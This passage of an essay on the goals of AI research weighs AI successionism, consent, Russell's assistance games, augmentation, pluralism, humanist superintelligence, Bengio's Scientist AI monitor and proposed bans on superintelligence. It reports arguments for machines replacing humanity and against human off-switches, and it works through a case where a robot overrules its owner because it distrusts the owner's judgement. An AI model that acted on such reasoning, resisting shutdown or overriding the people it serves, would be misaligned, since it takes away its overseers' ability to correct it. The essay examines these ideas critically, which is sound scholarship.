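Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, attacks this reasoning in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He revives a thought experiment about a "utility monster" that gets so much pleasure from resources that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and think digital minds could be among them. Hendrycks quotes their claim that total well-being would eventually be much greater if such minds, "rather than life as we know it", populated the world.

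Suppose a digital mind gets 1,000 times as much well-being as a person from the same resources. Total well-being would then be 1,000 if machines had all the resources, compared with 1 if people had them all. Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise in which machines get 99.99% and people get 0.01%. This gives a total of about 999.9, so leaving something for people barely reduces the total.

Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium. But on Bostrom's earlier figure of 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, 0.01% would be a billion stars, and people now depend on one. Hendrycks's better objection is that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. Some utilitarians might give up guaranteed human survival for a chance of vastly more well-being.

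Yet this argument does not favour maximising intelligence. Suppose a data centre can run either one brilliant mind with a well-being of 10, or 100 simple minds with a well-being of 5 each. A total utilitarian would choose the simple minds, because their combined well-being is 500.

We can separate the value of intelligence from that of happiness by imagining a village of 1,000 people of modest ability who enjoy their work, their friends and their children. Someone offers to replace them with 1,000 geniuses who would be exactly as happy. A total utilitarian would be indifferent, apart from any suffering the change caused. Someone who thought intelligence had intrinsic value would have a reason to accept. I suspect most of us would think the offer monstrous, partly because the villagers would die and partly because nothing was wrong with their lives.

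Suppose instead that nobody dies and we are choosing which village will exist on an uninhabited planet. The geniuses now look more attractive, perhaps because we imagine the symphonies they would write. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, since some pleasures are higher than others. So intelligence may add value to a conscious life even if it has no value without consciousness. This could be a reason to create intelligent minds somewhere, but not to replace the people who already exist.

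### Bias in favour of humans

Larry Page reportedly called efforts to protect humanity from AI "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense" (Jacobin, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, 2024). Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Sutton similarly said he does not think there is "anything sacred about human DNA", in an interview quoted by Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. In his slides, he told people to lose their sense of entitlement and include AIs in their circle of empathy.

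If an AI can suffer, it seems arbitrary to ignore its suffering because it runs on silicon. But equal consideration protects people too. Opposing speciesism doesn't require people to give up the planet, just as opposing racism doesn't require them to give their house to a stranger of another race. Rejecting speciesism removes one reason for preferring humans, but preferring machines would still need a justification, such as their intelligence or their experiences.

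Sutton also objects to making AIs into slaves. His slides define a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. He warned that superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries, and proposed sharing power under laws and customs that let humans and AIs cooperate. He does not want autonomy for every system, and Rifat reports that he made an exception for self-driving vehicles. His objection to slavery is a serious argument if AIs have wills of their own, but it is at least as good a reason not to build such AIs until we know how to treat them.

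### Children or strangers

Moravec called intelligent robots our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. Sutton uses the comparison to criticise attempts to control AI, asking whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. No decent parent would, but parents can have a child without endangering everyone else, and they usually know roughly what a child will grow into.

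Suppose an agency replaces a girl's parents with two strangers who are cleverer, equally kind and better at helping with homework. The household's average intelligence rises, but the girl and her parents all lose something that the strangers' intelligence cannot make up for. People do not love their parents for being the best available, and would not exchange them for better ones.

A defender of succession can reply that AIs learn from what people have written, so they may inherit more of our culture than a distant biological descendant would. Sutton told Patel that it feels like a choice whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements or to be horrified because they are not us. But if it is a choice, regarding them as offspring cannot show that succession would be good, because the same machines would do the same things whichever we chose.

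Patel answered that kinship is not enough, since the Nazis were human and we would not want to hand power to a future generation of them. He suggested giving AIs good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values everyone can agree on, but he accepted that parents teach general principles. He added that any change should be voluntary.

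The claim is more convincing when the successors are people who have changed. Sutton has described the prize as learning to "create (or become) beings of greater intelligence", according to Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022). In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI but still want transformed versions of themselves, perhaps uploaded to computers, to take over from our species. Torres considers this just as dangerous. But if an uploaded copy of a person would be that person, some people would have a personal reason to welcome succession.

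It can be hard to tell which version someone has in mind. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.) Many people took this to mean that machines should replace us, according to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

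### Consent

Even if succession would make the world better, it might be wrong to impose it. A surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting the organs, but hardly anyone thinks the surgeon should. Sutton's own condition that change should be voluntary may rule out succession, since nobody could opt out of a world that machines ran.

Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, makes this objection to a milder proposal, in which people survive but a benevolent AI decides the direction of civilisation. She finds it hard to see how most of humanity would have consented to this. Sutton might answer that most people have never had much influence over governments or atomic bombs. That is true, but it could equally be a reason to give them more influence.

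The milder proposal was publicly disputed in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a clash over whether people should willingly step aside. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will to AI, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

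Hendrycks fears that some people would release AIs capable of taking over without public consent. In his AI Frontiers essay, he imagines utilitarians doing this after the public votes to keep humans in control, because they see that outcome as a terrible loss of future well-being. He cites estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. These are Critch's own estimates, not survey results. Hendrycks's argument also relies heavily on personal ties between AI companies and the effective altruism movement, though he accepts that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

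Hendrycks's case against utilitarianism rests mostly on how appalling its conclusions seem. That is some evidence against it, but slave owners were also appalled by the idea that their slaves' interests mattered as much as their own. He prefers a theory he calls Eigenism, in which people care more about others the more closely connected they are. It explains why we shouldn't replace our families with happier strangers, but without careful limits it could also excuse caring very little about foreigners.

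Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, suggests that the idea of succession appeals to people partly because it relieves the tension of working on something dangerous. He may well be right, but that would not show that the idea is false.

### People now alive and irreversibility

Sutton said that human extinction would be acceptable if people were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be. The people who died could not enjoy that better universe. On a person-affecting view, minds that never exist lose nothing, so deciding not to build successors would have no victims, while a succession that killed people would have billions. Total utilitarians reject this view because they think possible happy lives count too.

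But even a total utilitarian has a strong reason to wait. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, and if unconscious machines replaced humanity, all future well-being might be lost. As Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste*, a delay loses little when the future could last for billions of years, so it could be worth waiting even 1,000 years to find out whether the machines would feel anything.

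Waiting is also risky, because people might get used to owning conscious machines and refuse ever to free them, or a dictator might use obedient AI to stay in power permanently. These risks are reasons to study machine consciousness and protect democratic institutions in the meantime. But if postponing succession turned out to be a mistake, people could usually still change their minds, which would be impossible after extinction.

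## Other goals proposed for AI research

People who reject succession still have to decide what AI researchers should aim for. Premise 5 of the argument for maximisation is that no other aim would do as well as increasing machine intelligence. In principle, aiming directly at people's benefit seems hard to improve on. Someone with that aim can build more intelligent machines when doing so would help people and stop when it wouldn't, whereas a maximiser has to continue even then.

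But a simple aim sometimes gets better results than a more worthwhile one. A runner who tries to beat last month's time may end up healthier than one who just tries to be healthy, because a stopwatch measures progress clearly every day. Any goal proposed in place of maximisation therefore has to make clear what counts as success and what researchers should not do.

### Beneficial AI

In January 2015, thousands of people, including many leading AI researchers, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. It called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial as well as more capable, and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Two years later, researchers and others met at Asilomar in California and agreed on 23 principles. The first was that the goal of AI research should be to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence".

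The Asilomar principle rejects intelligence as an end in itself but forbids very little, since nearly any company can say that its products are beneficial. Russell proposes a more precise replacement for the standard model, in which machines pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. They would learn from what people choose, say and do, and from what people leave alone. In the mathematical version, called an assistance game, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each possibility and updates these probabilities as it watches the person.

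Suppose a household robot is clearing a garage and finds a box of old letters. If the owner wants the box gone, throwing it away is worth 10. If the owner treasures the letters, throwing them away is worth −40. Leaving the box is worth 0, and asking costs 1 because it interrupts the owner, who will then give the right answer:

| Chance that the owner wants the box gone | Throw it away | Ask first | Leave it | Best choice |
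|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −37.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Leave it |
| 70% | −5 | 6 | 0 | Ask |
| 95% | 7.5 | 8.5 | 0 | Ask |
| 99% | 9.5 | 8.9 | 0 | Throw it away |

If there is a 70% chance that the owner wants the box gone, for example, throwing it away is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, while asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. The robot asks whenever that chance is between 10% and 97.5%. A robot built on the standard model, with the fixed objective of clearing the garage, would throw the letters away in every case.

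The same reasoning applies to the off switch. If the owner reaches for it, the robot has evidence that it is doing something the owner dislikes, so it has a reason to let the owner switch it off. Good's theorem applies here too, with the owner's decision as the free information. Russell also expects such machines to avoid changing things when they don't know how much people value them.

The robot defers only as long as it trusts the owner's judgement. Suppose it is 90% sure that the owner wants the box gone. Throwing it away is worth 5, and asking is worth 8 if the owner always answers correctly. But if the robot thinks the owner answers wrongly 30% of the time, asking is worth only 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 40 − 1 = 4.1, so it throws the box away without asking. Russell accepts that machines must allow for human mistakes, because otherwise a machine watching a chess game would conclude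 that the loser wanted to lose. But this allowance will sometimes give a machine a reason to overrule us.

The starting probabilities also matter. A robot that started out certain that nobody treasures old letters would never ask, and no evidence could change that belief.

### Who decides what is beneficial

A machine that knew everyone's preferences perfectly would still have to choose between people whose preferences conflict. Suppose a city's traffic system can send night-time lorries and cars down a quiet street, which would save 10,000 drivers one minute each but make 100 residents lose an hour's sleep each. The drivers would save 10,000 minutes in total and the residents would lose 6,000, so a machine that adds up minutes would divert the traffic, while a machine that gives priority to whoever would be worst off would leave it where it is. More information about the drivers and residents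 would not determine which rule the machine should use.

Russell lists other problems of this kind. The machine needs a way to decide whether to count the preferences of cruel people, and how to treat people who want to be richer than their neighbours, since they can't all succeed. People also change, so a machine built in 2022 might have to choose between what its owner wanted then and what they will want in 2035. It could also make preferences easier to satisfy by gradually changing them, as social-media algorithms did to get more clicks.

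Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would leave such questions to democratic processes in which everyone can question, debate and object to decisions, and decision-makers are accountable to those affected. This is more legitimate than leaving each company to decide what benefits humanity, as OpenAI's mission statement does. But it would not guarantee good answers, since the drivers would outvote the residents by 100 to 1.

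Russell is also pessimistic about enforcement. Even if researchers worked out how to build provably beneficial machines, someone could leave out the safeguards, and we have not been good at stopping malicious software.

### Helping people think

A second tradition aims to make people more capable. In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his thinking time. He spent about 85% of it preparing to think, for example by finding data and plotting graphs. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he proposed that computers take over this routine work while people set the goals and judge the results.

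Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who later invented the computer mouse, called a similar aim "augmenting human intellect" in a 1962 report. He treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as a single system, and thought improving any part could make the person better at solving problems. He showed how much tools matter by tying a pencil to a brick, which badly slowed his writing.

If the goal is augmentation, an unintelligent program that saves a scientist an afternoon of plotting graphs is a greater success than a program that wins at chess on its own. Augmentation allows for intelligent machines, but it counts against machines that take over a whole job when people could do it as well or better with a machine's help.

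The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made an economic argument for this tradition in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. He thinks that AI researchers, influenced by Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person, have concentrated too much on imitating people. An employer can replace a worker with a machine that imitates them. Workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power and later political influence, and the trap is that they can then no longer change the direction of the technology. If a machine instead helps workers do something new, the employer still needs them.

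Brynjolfsson also argues that imitating people produces less value. If machines had taken over every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery but no vaccines. This is a good argument against machines that only copy what people already do, but a much weaker one against machines that can make discoveries themselves.

It is also hard to separate helping workers from replacing them. Suppose a firm's ten accountants each prepare 50 tax returns a month, and new software lets each prepare 100. The software helps every accountant who uses it. But if customers still want only 500 returns a month, the firm needs only five accountants. If lower prices bring in another 500 returns, it can keep all ten.

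Evidence about current systems is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, the workers solved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and beginners improved the most. But in August 2025 Brynjolfsson and other colleagues reported that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed jobs. The losses were mostly in jobs where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

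Both studies predate today's agents, which can do much longer tasks. OpenAI's researchers, for example, now give agents well-defined research tasks. This looks more like delegating to a junior colleague than using a better tool, and many other jobs may change in the same way.

Several unions, including the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). A text in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* similarly favours controllable tools that "amplify rather than diminish human potential". Teachers and actors have an interest in not being replaced, but so do most people who work for a living.

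The harder problem for the aim of partnership between people and machines is that people may stop adding anything. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a good player working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but now the player would mostly add mistakes. Licklider expected that machines would eventually do most thinking better than people, and thought the partnership might last ten years or 500. An aim that was right in 1960 could therefore stop making sense, unless people want to keep doing some things that machines do better, as they do with chess.

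### Many specific goals

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to having one grand goal at all. They describe six traps that make it harder for a field to choose its goals well, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word for different goals | Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman both declared in 2026 that AGI had arrived, without giving a definition |
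| Supercharging bad science | Vague goals lead to claims that nobody can test | Researchers described a model's ability to link objects to their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People present a choice about values as a technical matter | Legg and Hutter's universal measure has to give some tasks more weight than others |
| Goal lottery | Luck or money determines which goals people adopt | Researchers chase top scores on benchmarks that are a poor guide to how well a model works in practice |
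| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off difficult decisions | If a company says its system works in any environment, engineers have no standard conditions in which to test it |
| Normalised exclusion | Affected people and outside experts have no say | Image-recognition software mistook Black people for gorillas in 2015, and the problem persisted more than eight years later |

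The first example is more recent than their paper, and the others are theirs.

They recommend that researchers state their goals more specifically, pursue many of them in different ways, and involve more communities and disciplines in choosing them. For instance, a hospital might want software that halves the time it takes to read a scan without missing more tumours. Everyone would know what success meant, and doctors and patients could say whether it was worth having. Their proposal would still allow work on AGI but would spread computing power more evenly across projects.

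The history of deep learning, the method behind today's language models, supports the case against a single shared goal for AI research. Most researchers neglected deep learning for decades, while industry invested in expert systems, which applied hand-written rules. A field that backs several approaches is less likely to lose decades to one mistaken bet. Critics of a single goal for AI don't oppose shared goals in every case, and accept that strong agreement may be crucial in responding to climate change.

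One reply is that researchers only need a better definition of AGI. Some have proposed levels of AGI, modelled on the standard levels of driving automation, with the risks specified at each level. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that this could avoid some of the traps. But they point out that AGI attracts people largely because it offers one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think no definition could now remove the hype attached to the word.

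A stronger reply is that general systems have outperformed special-purpose ones on many tasks. Researchers spent decades building separate programs to translate, summarise and answer questions, and a single language model now does all three better than most of those programs did. In psychology, Centaur usually predicted people's choices better than models built for particular experiments. Someone who wanted only better translation might have done best to fund a general language model.

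This shows that a general system can be a good means to a specific goal. A hospital can use a general model to read scans and judge it only by how well it reads them. But the reply does weaken the claim that resources should be spread more evenly. If one expensive model is the best starting point for a hundred different projects, the people behind those projects may end up paying for much the same research as people who want AGI.

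### Humanist superintelligence

Microsoft aims for superhuman ability, but only within limits. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposes systems that start from particular problems, work mostly in one domain and have real restrictions on their autonomy. His plan rules out "an unbounded and unlimited entity" that acts largely on its own. He defines success as healthier and happier lives, and writes that people should reject any technology that fails to advance human civilisation.

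His main example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft tested a system called MAI-DxO on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it diagnosed up to 85% correctly, compared with about 20% for doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, so the comparison exaggerates the system's advantage over a real hospital. MAI-DxO is also an awkward example of a limited system, because Microsoft limited its task more than its intelligence. It is an "orchestrator" that coordinates other models, and it got its best results with o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

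Another of Suleyman's examples is an AI companion that helps everyone learn, act and be productive. This doesn't sound much like a system for one domain, since helping someone with whatever they have to do that day is a very general task.

A narrow system would still be safer in some ways. A program that knows about nothing except X-rays can't plan to stop people from switching it off. But if general models keep outperforming narrow ones, a company that builds only narrow ones will lose customers to one that doesn't. Suleyman admits that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, which he calls a collective action problem. He says solving it will take coordination between companies and governments. He also says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could keep control of a system designed to keep getting smarter than them.

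### Understanding without acting

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would limit what AI does rather than what it knows. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that AI researchers have modelled AI on people, who have both intelligence and agency, the ability to change the world to achieve goals. They think intelligence can exist without agency. For example, a weather forecaster can predict a storm without wanting it to rain.

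They propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One develops theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Researchers could use the system to make scientific discoveries, to study how to build more advanced AI safely, or to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose an AI agent tries to change software at a power station, and the Scientist AI estimates a 2% chance of serious harm. If the operators accept no more than 1%, the system blocks the change.

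In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, describes two training choices meant to keep the system from acquiring goals. The first is to label the data so that the system learns to distinguish "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true". The system then treats a text in which a character begs not to be switched off as something to explain rather than imitate. The second is never to reward the system for what happens after people act on its answers, so it has no incentive to manipulate them.

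A prediction can still affect events. For example, a forecast that one candidate is sure to win might keep the other candidate's supporters at home. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes any advantage in making a self-fulfilling prediction, though voters who heard the forecast might still stay at home.

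Bengio's team published a mathematical case for the system's safety in July 2026. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. The team proved that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce such a predictor, partly because training penalises inaccurate probabilities and doesn't push the predictor towards coordinated mistakes. LawZero says the proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off errors or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

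That last exception matters a great deal, because customers want agents. Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that his next step was to build one from the predictor, as Wiblin reports. The system would estimate the chance that each possible action achieves the user's goal and the chance that it does harm. Suppose there are three ways to cut a factory's energy bill:

| Action | Chance of reaching the goal | Chance of serious harm |
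|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% |
| B | 80% | 0.5% |
| C | 60% | 0.1% |

With a limit of 1% on serious harm, the system would choose B. The system would then be an agent, though people would have openly given it its goals. It would again depend on whether they had described the goal and the harms well enough. Bengio hopes to extend the safety guarantees to such agents.

Cost and time are more immediate problems. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions. Critics argue that the leading companies are moving so fast that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio replied that the stakes are too high not to try several approaches. He also asked the companies not to let AI systems they can't trust design the next generation, which is close to what OpenAI plans to do with its automated researcher.

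### Refusal for now

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". By superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute means AI that is much better than every human at practically every kind of mental work. The statement sets no new goal for research, and ordinary AI tools would remain legal.

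The signatories include Bengio, Russell and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Russell as saying that the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

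Hardin also reports a poll by the institute in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because someone who wants more regulation may still want their country to develop it first. The 64% figure is a better guide to support for the Statement.

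According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the Statement counterproductive. He feared that only a global body with nearly unchecked power could enforce it. Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He is probably right, since an inspector can see a child in a factory more easily than a training run in a data centre.

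Ball said that he would have kept quiet if the Statement had opposed superintelligence forever. The condition that it first be proved safe worried him, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. Scientists can hardly agree that a system is safe if nobody may build anything like it to test. They could learn a good deal from weaker systems, but in Bostrom's models, pausing late is often better because researchers can then test the actual system. The Statement also sets no figure for "broad" or "strong", so its supporters could always say that the conditions were unmet, and a government eager to proceed could claim to have satisfied them.

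Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* objects more broadly that trying to halt technological progress is futile and potentially dangerous. The Montreal Protocol's phase-out of ozone-depleting refrigerants is evidence that such efforts need not be futile, though superintelligence would be much harder to give up.

Politicians in the United States and Britain have since tried to ban superintelligence by law. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose a permanent ban in the United States, a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules, and up to 20 years in prison for violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but that it has little chance in the present Congress. Stan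 (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the British prime minister to support a ban, and that the government refused.

What a ban on superintelligence would cover depends heavily on the definition. The American bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than outperforming everyone at essentially everything. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this would include AI already in use. That seems a fair reading of the bill's summary, and many people who signed the Statement would presumably not want to ban software they use every day.

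### Whether these aims replace the goal claim

Most of these proposals put conditions on the goal of greater machine intelligence without rejecting it. Russell hopes for provably beneficial systems of "arbitrary intelligence", so he sets no upper limit on intelligence as long as the machines keep deferring to people. Suleyman wants superhuman AI doctors. People who signed the Statement can still want better AI tools soon, and even superintelligence once the Statement's two conditions are met.

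Engelbart's augmentation and the pluralism of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues come closer to replacing greater machine intelligence as the goal of AI. Engelbart would judge a machine by what people can do with it, so making it more intelligent would have no value unless that helped them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would remove intelligence from the goals of AI research, though many of the remaining goals would need more capable machines.

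All of these aims allow people to stop or hold back in some circumstances, so none fits the maximisation claim. Bengio's comes closest, because he expects a Scientist AI to become safer as well as more accurate with more computing power, and so has no safety reason to limit how much it understands. Someone could try to defend maximising understanding on that basis, but they would still have to show that each further improvement was worth making.

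Supporters of maximising intelligence could reply that "beneficial" is too vague to guide anyone, and that companies will build whatever sells and call it beneficial. The term is vague. Most of the researchers who answered the AAAI survey put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of AGI, but they could easily disagree about what balance is acceptable. Intelligence is also a less clear target than it looks, because someone has to choose the tasks and their weights. And a clear target can be the wrong one. A runner who cares only about finishing times has a reason to take dangerous drugs, while one who runs to stay healthy can still time their runs and ignore the results when injured.
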